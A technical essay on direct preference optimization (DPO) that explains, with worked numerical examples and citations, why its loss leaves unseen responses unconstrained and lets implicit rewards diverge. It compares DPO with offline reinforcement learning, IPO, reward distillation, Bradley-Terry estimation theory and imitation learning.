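Policy B is policy A with both compared probabilities divided by 20 and the remainder given to the unseen response. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the best policy is undefined and the KL penalty fails. They find the same problem in IPO. The penalty in the original objective, shown in the last column of the table, would separate the two policies, but DPO never computes it. The derivation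 of DPO builds the penalty into the ratios between all responses, but the data here determine only one of those ratios.

With $\beta = 1$, policy B is the right policy if the unseen response deserves a reward 3.9 higher than the preferred one. Nobody compared the unseen response with anything, so the data can't rule this out, and neither could more judgments on the same two responses.

Training won't necessarily produce policy B just because the loss permits it. If a model stores a separate score for each response and makes probabilities proportional to the exponential of the score, each DPO update raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the unseen one's unchanged. Starting from the reference model in the table, training reaches the 99-to-1 ratio with probabilities of 0.943 for the preferred response, 0.010 for the rejected one and 0.047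 for the unseen one, so the unseen response loses probability.

The result depends on the starting probabilities, though. If the reference probabilities are 0.1 for the preferred response, 0.7 for the rejected one and 0.2 for the unseen one, the same updates at first take more probability from the rejected response than they add to the preferred one, and the rest goes to the unseen one. By the time the compared responses are equally likely, at 0.363 each, the unseen response has risen from 0.2 to 0.274. It falls again if training continues. In real language models, responses share parameters instead of having separately stored scores, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of responses that are in no pair. We therefore can't use this calculation to work out where the probability goes.

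### Unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning has its own trouble with unseen actions, which starts in the estimated values. Q-learning moves its estimate for a recorded action $a$ in situation $s$ toward

$$r + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below one. The recorded data contain $a$, but the action with the highest estimate in $s'$ may be one that nobody tried there. The target then contains what Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called extrapolation error, a mistaken value for an unseen action.

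They demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the standard algorithm deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In one experiment, an agent controlled the robot and stored everything that happened. A second agent learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but never controlled the robot while learning. The second agent did much worse than the first in every trial. The experiment by Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney with active and passive copies of an agent has much the same design.

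In another experiment, a fully trained expert agent supplied a million steps of data. Copying the expert would have been enough, but the learner soon began to take actions that the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. The estimates were still unstable when Fujimoto and colleagues made the data more varied by adding heavy random noise to the actions during collection.

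Taking the maximum selects overestimated values, even if extrapolation error isn't positive on average. If a hundred unseen actions are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average.

Fujimoto and colleagues responded with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model learns which actions appear in the data and proposes similar ones, and the agent chooses the proposal with the highest estimated value. This removes most unfamiliar actions from consideration, but it didn't fully solve the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing offline methods on data from a single behaviour policy and found that they did no better than that policy.

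Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the values instead of restricting the actions. One version of their method adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest value when one value stands out, so reducing it mainly lowers the highest estimates. The other term raises the estimates for actions in the data. Suppose that two recorded actions, equally common in the data, have estimated values of 1 and 0, and an unseen action has an estimate of 3. One gradient descent step on the bracketed expression raises the estimates for the recorded actions in proportion to 0.39 and 0.46 and lowers the estimate for the unseen one in proportion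 to 0.84. If a high estimate for a recorded action is justified, the ordinary loss on recorded rewards pulls it back up, but no recorded reward supports the unseen action, so its estimate stays low.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the values learned this way do not overestimate the policy's average return. They report final returns two to five times those of earlier offline methods on many tasks, especially with complex mixtures of data.

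If a policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, the bracket in the penalty equals the average negative log-probability of the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning therefore adds behaviour cloning's log loss to value learning. The DPO loss has no such term, and it does not reward the policy for keeping the compared responses probable as a group.

By the test of shared steps, extrapolation error and DPO's failure are only similar. Both begin with data that leave something undetermined. The simplest case that Fujimoto and colleagues analyze, where a table stores each value separately, is very close to DPO. An unseen action keeps its initial value because no update changes it, just as the unseen response kept its score in the example above. But Q-learning then takes a maximum over its estimates, so the policy moves toward overrated actions. In DPO, the unseen response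 gains probability because training takes it from the compared responses, or because an update to shared parameters happens to raise it. DPO doesn't search for the response with the highest implicit reward. Q-learning also builds estimates out of other estimates, which spreads an error from one situation to the next, and DPO does not.

### The null space in Contrastive Preference Learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gave a much closer description of the DPO problem in October 2023, less than five months after DPO appeared. The paper extended direct learning from preferences to tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot arm. Rafailov and Finn also worked on DPO.

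People in this setting compare segments, which are short sequences of situations and actions. Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage of an action equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\alpha$ is now the weight on randomness. They can therefore put the policy's log-probabilities directly into the preference model, much as DPO does with its implicit reward. For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$, the loss is

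$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t\in\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{t\in\sigma^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big)$$

They show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action, both segments start from the same situation, and the derivation includes a reference model.

To find which policies have the same loss, they list the log-probabilities of all situation-action pairs in one long vector, $\log\pi$. Each comparison becomes a row of a matrix $X$, with positive entries for the preferred segment, negative entries for the rejected one and zeros everywhere else. The loss depends on the policy only through the product $X\log\pi$, so it stays the same under any change to $\log\pi$ that $X$ maps to zero. These changes form the null space of $X$.

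With three responses and one comparison, $X$ has a single row, $(1, -1, 0)$. Moving from policy A to policy B lowers the log-probability of each compared response by 3.00 and raises that of the unseen one by 1.57. Multiplying the row by this change gives $-3.00 + 3.00 + 0 = 0$, so the change lies in the null space of $X$. In realistic problems, the possible situation-action pairs far outnumber the comparisons, so the null space is usually large.

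Probabilities must also sum to one, and most changes in the null space violate this. Hejna and colleagues therefore shift the log-probabilities of the compared actions along a direction in the null space, then adjust the probability of an action absent from the data so that the total stays at one. If such an action exists and has enough probability to absorb the change, the result is a proper policy with the same loss. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, so it has no poor local minima, but it is not strictly convex, so its minimum can be a flat region rather than a single point.

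Their smallest example has three actions, of which people compared only the first two, and each of those won half the time. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit these comparisons perfectly. DPO therefore doesn't constrain the probability of unseen responses even when neither compared response always wins and no probability approaches zero during training.

Hejna and colleagues treat this as an offline reinforcement-learning problem and say so. They appeal to the pessimism principle, cite earlier work on it, and conclude that a policy should not put its most likely actions outside the data. Their remedy is to multiply the rejected segment's term by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For single actions and $\alpha = 1$, the loss becomes

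$$-\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi(a^+) + \pi(a^-)^{\lambda}}$$

Without $\lambda$, raising both log-probabilities by the same amount does not change the loss. With $\lambda$, the loss falls because the increase counts fully for the preferred action but only partly for the rejected one. In the example with equal wins, both policies have an average loss of 0.69 under the original formula. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so training now favors keeping probability on the compared actions.

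This remedy breaks ties, but it doesn't always keep probability on the data. For the earlier prompt where one response always wins, policy A has a loss of 0.107 with $\lambda = 0.5$. A policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.04, the rejected one $10^{-10}$ and the unseen one all the rest has a loss of only 0.00025, because pushing the rejected response down far enough outweighs the regularizer.

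The experiments don't show how much the regularizer matters. Contrastive Preference Learning beat the earlier offline methods on five of six robot-manipulation tasks with simulated preferences. Hejna and colleagues show the effect of varying $\lambda$ on only one task in the main paper, and there the method generally performed well at every value they tried.

### Counterexamples and measurements for language models

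Language-model researchers took up the problem in 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the policies that DPO and RLHF can produce from the same preference data. It proves that every policy RLHF can find is also a solution for DPO, but that DPO also has solutions that RLHF cannot find.

In Xu and colleagues' counterexample, the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 to the preferred response, 0.5 to the rejected response and 0 to an unseen response. The best policy always gives the preferred response. DPO may instead produce probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, because the loss can't get any smaller once the rejected response has a probability of zero. RLHF can't produce this policy with any finite reward, because the KL penalty would be infinite, as in Song and colleagues' example.

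The theorem depends mostly on that zero. If the reference model gives every response some probability, as real language models do, then any policy that does the same is optimal for some reward, by Rafailov and colleagues' theorem. If the policy also fits the comparisons, so does that reward. RLHF could therefore reach the same policy if its reward model were strange enough. The counterexample shows less about language models than it seems to, but it does show how strange the reward model would have to be.

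Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, in which DPO raised the probability of an unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. This is direct evidence that training can produce the kind of increase that the loss permits, though the test involved few responses.

Their larger experiments are harder to interpret. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and safety, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when the reference model had been trained on general instruction data. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. This fits the idea that DPO is more likely to go wrong when the comparison data are unfamiliar to the reference model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the extra fine-tuning taught the model to be safe. PPO did better than DPO on both SafeRLHF and CodeContest, a set of competitive-programming problems.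 Neither benchmark measures how much probability moved to unseen responses.

*3D-Properties* (2024), which appeared two months later, lists a "dispersion effect on unseen responses" as one of three properties of DPO training. It attributes all three to the interaction between the gradients for preferred and rejected responses, and reports experiments on a toy model and on language models doing mathematics and following instructions.

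In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the movement of probability in a language model. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of the UltraFeedback preference dataset for 100 epochs, and tracked $\log(\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \pi_\theta(y_l|x))$. Under DPO this sum declined steadily. Probabilities must add up to one, so the probability that the compared responses lost went to other responses.

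The inference is valid, but the amount of probability that moves to other responses may be tiny. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, a response of two hundred tokens has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so reducing it to zero adds almost nothing to the others. The decline matters only if many similar responses become less likely at the same time, so that one style of answer replaces another. Cho and colleagues think this is likely because language models generalize across similar text, but they measured only the two recorded responses. A hundred passes over so little data is also far more repetition than ordinary training involves. The three-response example applies better to a real model if each "response" stands for a large group of similar ones.

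Cho and colleagues see the problem more directly in a toy model with four prompts and four responses per prompt. They compared two of the responses to each prompt and left out the other two. DPO failed to suppress some of the unseen responses, and adding a supervised loss on the preferred response worked better. They warn that this extreme setup may exaggerate how far a model moves from its reference.

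Cho and colleagues propose bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l|x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)$. The mixture can't fall to zero, so beyond some point the loss can improve only if the preferred response becomes more likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the bounded loss is 0.23 for policy A in the table and 1.80 for policy B, which is worse than the untrained reference model's 0.69. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with the bounded loss and 72.7 with DPO. They ran each configuration only once, so the gap could be partly chance.

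Cho and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, but not Contrastive Preference Learning, Fujimoto's work or Kumar's. Xu and colleagues cite none of those three in their main text either. The offline reinforcement-learning papers describe a different mechanism, so omitting them doesn't by itself make the failure a rediscovery. Contrastive Preference Learning describes the same mechanism, but it came after DPO, so it isn't an earlier account. The underlying gap in information is much older. A Bradley-Terry model can't rank an item that nobody has compared with the others, and DPO adds the requirement that a policy still give that item a probability.

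### Does an explicit reward model share the problem?

A separate reward model lacks the same information. Its loss also depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the comparisons don't limit the reward of an unseen response. The network assigns that reward by generalizing from responses it has seen. Jiang and colleagues point out that RLHF relies on this generalization when it scores the new policy's responses.

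RLHF can also produce policy B if the reward model generalizes badly. With $\beta = 0.1$, policy B is the optimum when the reward model rates the unseen response only 0.39 above the preferred one and the preferred one 0.46 above the rejected one. RLHF then moves toward the unseen response because its estimated reward is high. This is closer to extrapolation error than anything DPO does, because maximizing the estimated reward finds an overrated action and the fixed comparisons cannot correct it.

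RLHF still has an advantage when the reward model is roughly right. If PPO samples a response outside the preference data, the reward model can give it a low score, and training then makes that response less likely. Offline DPO gets no such signal because it doesn't sample responses during training. Xu and colleagues accept that the reward model may also be wrong outside the data, but argue that a penalty on sampled responses limits the harm.

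How much the penalty limits the harm depends on how unlikely the response was to begin with. In the three-response example, the reference model already gave the unseen response a probability of 0.2, and a small reward error was enough to overcome the penalty. If the zero in Xu and colleagues' counterexample were instead $10^{-50}$, the reward model would have to rate the unseen response 11.7 higher than the preferred one to make it nine times as likely, again with $\beta = 0.1$. A reward model with clipped scores could never produce that gap. The DPO loss would be the same either way.

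Researchers have since brought DPO's algebra back to offline reinforcement learning and found the same limitation. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that methods that learn from recorded pairs can't evaluate actions outside the data. Their method samples both actions in each pair from the current policy, and uses a learned $Q$ function and a learned model of the behaviour policy to set a target for the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. Unseen actions therefore enter the loss, but their targets depend on how well the two models extrapolate.

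## Why does the implicit reward grow without limit when one response always wins?

If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the DPO loss has no minimum, because a larger margin between their implicit rewards always lowers it. The winner's implicit reward can then grow without limit relative to the loser's. Azar, Rowland and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (October 2023) and also showed that no KL weight prevents this growth.

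### How certainty cancels the KL penalty

Suppose that judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and putting this gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The KL weight $\beta$ appears only in the exponent. A large $\beta$ brings the last factor close to 1, which keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small $\beta$ magnifies the preference. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the optimal ratios are as follows.

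| Win rate of $y_w$ | Reward gap | Ratio, $\beta = 10$ | Ratio, $\beta = 1$ | Ratio, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.12 | 3 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.25 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.58 | 99 | $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At a 90% win rate and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, and raising $\beta$ to 10 cuts it to 1.25. In the last row, where $p = 1$, $\beta$ has no effect because $p/(1-p)$ is infinite and so is every positive power of it. The optimal policy therefore gives the rejected response zero probability, however large the penalty.

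Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the logarithm of the odds. They write a general objective in which the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log odds, the best policy is the same one that RLHF and DPO aim for. The log odds rise by 0.41 when a win rate goes from 50% to 60%, and by the same amount when it goes from 99% to about 99.3%. The objective therefore puts as much weight on a tiny gain near certainty as on a large gain in the middle, and there is no upper limit on what it can gain.

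The finite entries in the table are less extreme than they look, because a long response spreads the change over many tokens, and a good policy may well need ratios of this size. The problem is the last row, where the loss has no finite target.

### One label per pair

The last row describes the usual case in preference data, even though few human preferences are unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of datasets either use a single rater for each pair or publish only the raters' combined judgment. If 80% of judges would prefer one response, a dataset with one label per pair still records a win rate of either 100% or 0%. One time in five, the label favours the worse response, and the loss then keeps falling as the probability of the better one approaches zero.

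Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that everyone shares with one that a single person reported. The second case needs more judgments. DPO treats the two cases the same because its loss contains only the label.

Collecting more judgments per pair helps fairly slowly. The probability that $m$ independent judges all agree is $p^m + (1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.8$, three judges all agree 52% of the time, five judges 33% and ten judges 11%, so even with ten labels per pair, 11% of pairs would still look certain. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) uses the same expression to bound the risk that Bradley-Terry estimates fail to exist. The estimates are finite if each compared pair has at least one win in each direction and a chain of comparisons connects all the items.

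### Ford's condition and separable data

Lester Ford Jr. published the exact condition for finite estimates in the Bradley-Terry model in 1957. The condition can be described using a graph with a point for each item and an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $i$ has beaten $j$ at least once. A finite set of best-fitting ratings exists, and is unique once we fix an arbitrary scale, if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition in this form.

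A chess club in which the seniors have won every game against the juniors shows why it is necessary. Adding 1 to every senior's rating improves the prediction for every game between the groups and doesn't change the predictions for games within each group. We can repeat this forever, so no finite ratings fit best. If one junior had beaten one senior, raising the seniors' ratings would eventually stop improving the fit, because very high senior ratings would make that result too improbable.

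In DPO, the players are responses, and only responses to the same prompt are compared, so Ford's condition has to hold for each prompt separately. If the dataset has one comparison per prompt, the only arrow runs from $y_w$ to $y_l$, and the condition fails for every prompt. Adding a second label that agrees with the first doesn't change this. Neither does ranking four responses to each prompt, because no arrow leads back to the top one. In the tabular case, where each response has its own adjustable score, DPO therefore has no finite solution on such data.

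The same thing happens in logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. The SAS documentation page *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* follows Albert and Anderson's 1984 classification, in which data have complete separation if some set of weights puts every observation on the correct side. Doubling those weights makes every prediction more confident and still correct, so no finite weights give the best fit. A Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two items, so complete separation there means that some reward ranks every recorded pair correctly. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* cites Ford alongside Albert and Anderson, so statisticians had already connected the two literatures.

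In a summary of his own work on such ratings, John Whelan describes a procedure that finds which ratios between items are zero, infinite or unconstrained by the results. These categories cover DPO's problems with both compared and unseen responses. When a pair has only one label, the ratio between its two responses is infinite, and the ratio between an unseen response and any other is unconstrained.

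Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent on completely separable data makes the weights of a logistic regression grow without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. The gradient from each observation shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident, so the growth slows but never stops.

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with the implicit reward in place of a rating, so in the tabular case Ford's result applies to it with only a change of notation. Azar and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry but not Ford, Albert and Anderson, or Soudry. By the definitions used here, the diverging reward is a rediscovery. Their contribution was to show its effect on the policy, which is that certainty about which response wins cancels the KL penalty. Neither Ford nor the logistic-regression literature had such a penalty.

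The DPO paper came closer to the old result, since it cites Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. Bong and Rinaldo restate Ford's condition and warn that the estimate may not exist even when comparisons connect all the items. *Direct Preference Optimization* cites their work on convergence and on the need to fix the arbitrary constant in the rewards for each prompt. Fixing that constant makes the rewards unique if they exist, but it doesn't make them finite.

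### A finite target for the margin

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to remove the infinity. They choose $\Psi(q) = q$, so the policy maximizes its probability of winning instead of the log odds. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits what the policy can gain by moving away from the reference model. For a recorded pair, define

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

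which is how far training has changed the log odds of the two responses. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which falls forever as $h$ grows. IPO minimizes

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

and this is smallest at a definite value. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target for $h$ is 5, so the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or 148. Past that point the loss pushes them back down. If people label the same pair many times and disagree, the conflicting targets of 5 and −5 average out. A 90% win rate, for example, multiplies the odds by 55. The factor increases smoothly up to certainty, and raising $\beta$ shrinks it in every case.

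In one of the paper's small tests, A had beaten B and C, and B had beaten C. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A at every value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed near the reference model when $\beta$ was large. Azar and colleagues expect responses with no wins to be much more common in real data than responses that beat all others, because when the set of possible responses is large, most of the sampled ones appear only once or twice. DPO pushes the probability of a response with no wins toward zero on very little evidence.

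IPO's fixed target has a drawback. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a chain in which B beats A and C beats B. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO puts C ahead of A by 10 in log odds, 5 for each link. A direct judgement that C is better than A should make us more confident in C, but it reduces C's lead to 6.7, because IPO now has a target of 5 for that pair too and must compromise between the three targets. Like DPO, IPO does not determine the probability of unseen responses. Azar and colleagues' proof that its solution is unique assumes that the data distribution covers the same responses as the reference model.

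### Disjoint pairs and distillation

Fisch and colleagues make the tabular argument explicit for whole datasets. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. They prove that, for any $\beta$, the ratio of each preferred response's probability to its rejected partner's must tend to infinity in any policy that minimizes the DPO loss. A policy reaches the minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses falls to zero while each preferred response keeps some probability, however small. In terms of Ford's condition, each pair is two players who play each other once and play no one else.

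The result extends Xu and colleagues' three-response counterexample to whole datasets. A policy achieves the lowest possible loss if it gives each preferred response a probability of $10^{-9}$, each rejected response a probability of zero, and the remaining probability to text that isn't in the dataset.

As a remedy, Fisch and colleagues bring back a separate reward model $r$, fitted to the comparisons in the usual way, but without reinforcement learning. The policy learns to match the gaps between the reward model's scores:

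$$\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}\Big)^2$$

Fisch and colleagues call this reward model distillation. The two responses need no preference label because the reward model scores both. If the reward model scores the responses in one pair 2.2 apart and those in another 0.4 apart, dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives targets of 22 and 4 for the change in log odds. IPO would set both targets to 5. Fisch and colleagues point out that IPO is the special case in which every preferred response earns a reward of 1 and every rejected one earns 0. If the training pairs cover all possible responses and the rewards are finite, the policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the original penalized objective.

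A finite target can still produce a very large ratio. At a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% win rate, the policy reaches the same ratio of 3.5 billion as in the table. The advantage over DPO is that the target stays fixed as training continues.

### How far real training gets

Training stops before the margins become infinite, so the practical effect depends on how far they have grown by then. Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but can't change what training converges to. This is right, but for any realistic number of steps, $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves. For a single pair with a separate score for each response, trained by plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, multiplying the odds by $e^{20}$ takes about 420 steps with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 240 million with $\beta = 1$. In the second case the margin has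 to reach 20, where the gradient is almost zero.

Azar and colleagues saw a much faster collapse in their small tests partly because they used Adam. This optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so shrinking gradients slow it far less than they slow plain gradient descent. Language-model training normally uses Adam or a close relative, so the figure of 240 million understates the risk in practice.

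Early stopping limits the growth directly. Engineers track the loss on held-out comparisons and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss. Very confident wrong predictions raise this loss sharply. A margin of −10 gives a loss of about 10, while increasing a margin from 5 to 10 reduces the loss by less than 0.01. So the held-out loss starts rising while the training loss is still falling. But in a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues find that pairs of similar responses degenerate sooner than pairs of very different ones, so a single stopping point may be too late for some pairs and too early for others.

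Shared parameters can, in principle, prevent the divergence. Suppose the reward depended only on which response was longer, and the longer one won 61% of the time, as it did in the summarization data that Fisch and colleagues used. No weight on length could rank every pair correctly, so the data would not be separable, and the best reward gap would be $\log(0.61/0.39)$, about 0.45. Conflicting labels on different pairs would limit the gap just as conflicting labels on the same pair do. A language model falls between this case and the tabular one. With billions of parameters and perhaps tens of thousands of comparisons, it can probably find some way to rank every training pair correctly, which makes the data separable again. Sharing parameters may make that ranking slow to learn, but the loss still has no minimum at a finite reward gap.

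If training got close to the theoretical optimum, the model would make the preferred response far more likely than the rejected one in every training pair. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which $\pi_\theta(y_w|x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, on the validation sets of common preference datasets. But a wide range of openly available models, trained with DPO or RLHF, scored below 60%.

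They then trained models of three sizes with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, using three random seeds each, and tracked 1,000 sampled training pairs. The loss fell steadily and most margins grew. But in the run they show in detail, with Pythia-2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

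The implicit rewards can rank a pair correctly even when the policy doesn't, because they measure the change from the reference model, while ranking accuracy depends on the final probabilities. The policy ranks a pair correctly only once the implicit reward margin exceeds $\beta$ times the reference model's log odds against the preferred response. If each token has a probability of one half, a preferred response that is 72 tokens longer than the rejected one starts about $e^{50}$ times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin must then exceed 5, where the loss on that pair is only 0.007. Preferred responses are often longer, so part of the low accuracy is an effect of length. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B-DPO on the AlpacaFarm validation set rose from 42% to 54%, which is still poor.

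They compare these results with the accuracy of a policy that optimizes the objective perfectly, using the actual share of raters who preferred each response. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, this ideal accuracy is typically 98% with the length adjustment and 99% without it. The formula gives infinity for unanimous votes, so they replaced those with a share slightly below 100%. If only a few people rated each pair, many unanimous votes overstate the true agreement, and the ideal accuracies are probably too high. The gap is still large enough to show that practical DPO stops far from its optimum.

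As the theory predicts, the margins keep growing and misranked pairs eventually flip if training goes on long enough, but ordinary runs stop much earlier. Even in a run that stops early, the policy can get worse well before any probability is close to zero. During a single epoch of DPO, Chen and colleagues saw ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rise together at first. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the held-out loss were still improving, which is a form of overoptimization.

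### Does an explicit reward model diverge too?

An explicit reward model minimizes the same loss on the same comparisons, so with one label per pair and enough parameters, its reward gaps would also grow without limit. Reinforcement learning on those rewards would then drive the probabilities of the rejected responses toward zero, again for any value of $\beta$.

Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because engineers underfit the reward model, regularizing it and stopping its training while the reward gaps are still finite. The KL penalty is then weighed against a finite reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

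If the reward model stops at a gap of 3, the best policy multiplies the odds of the two responses by $e^{3/\beta}$, and DPO multiplies them by the same factor if it stops at a margin of 3. But a separate reward model gives engineers more control. They can limit its scores, check them on new comparisons and retrain it without changing the policy. They can then let the reinforcement learning run toward its optimum, which is finite. In DPO the reward and the policy are the same network, so limiting one limits the other, and any extra training meant to improve the writing also inflates the rewards.

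Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, even when human preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward minimizes the loss. When each pair has only one label, no such reward exists if the model is flexible enough, so the theorem doesn't apply. The policy each method produces then depends on when its training stops, and there is no reason to expect the two policies to match.

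Distillation adds a separate reward model to DPO while keeping the training offline, so it tests fairly directly how much that reward model helps. Fisch and colleagues trained on sets of 30,000 summarization pairs and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80%. A separate "oracle" reward model, which tends to favour longer summaries, supplied the labels and judged the results. When the longer summary won at most half the training pairs, distillation did significantly better than both DPO and IPO. The distilled reward model had learned from the same skewed comparisons as DPO, so the gain can't have come from better labels. Distilling several reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, gave the best results in these conditions.

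On the Anthropic helpfulness data, where Fisch and colleagues introduced no bias, the benefit almost disappeared. A Gemini judge preferred the distilled policy to the original fine-tuned model 65.6% of the time, and preferred DPO to that model 64.2% of the time. When the distilled policy and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties. In the summarization experiments, the researchers had used validation data to choose $\beta$ and which version of each policy to keep. If they did the same here, careful tuning and early stopping may already have given DPO most of the protection that a finite target provides.

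## Had imitation learning already met implicit rewards that diverge?

Researchers in imitation learning were deriving rewards from value functions well before DPO, and they had trouble keeping those rewards finite. In imitation learning, the data are expert demonstrations instead of comparisons, and the learner looks for a reward that makes the expert's actions sensible choices. If the expert always chooses the same action in a situation, a larger reward for that action always fits the data better, just as a larger margin does in DPO.

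### A deterministic expert

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues and Ziebart's 2010 thesis, assumes that the expert's choices become exponentially more likely as their reward rises. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w\cdot f$, and the learner picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Setting the gradient to zero gives a matching condition,

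$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f]$$

so the fitted policy must have the same average features as the expert.

Suppose a commuter can take routes of 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the model's only feature is time, with a weight $w$ on each minute saved. At $w = 0$ the model chooses each route equally often and averages 20 minutes. At $w = 0.1$ it averages 14.2 minutes, and at $w = 0.5$ it averages 10.07. If the commuter always takes the fastest route, the model must average exactly 10 minutes to match, but a softmax gives the slower routes some probability at every finite weight. Because 10 is on the boundary of the averages the model can produce, fitting the model increases the weight without limit.

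A deterministic expert doesn't always make the weights diverge. If the commuter always takes the 20-minute route, $w = 0$ satisfies the condition, although the resulting policy chooses another route two thirds of the time. The weights diverge only if some reward of the assumed form makes the expert's choices better than the alternatives. This is the same separation condition as in logistic regression.

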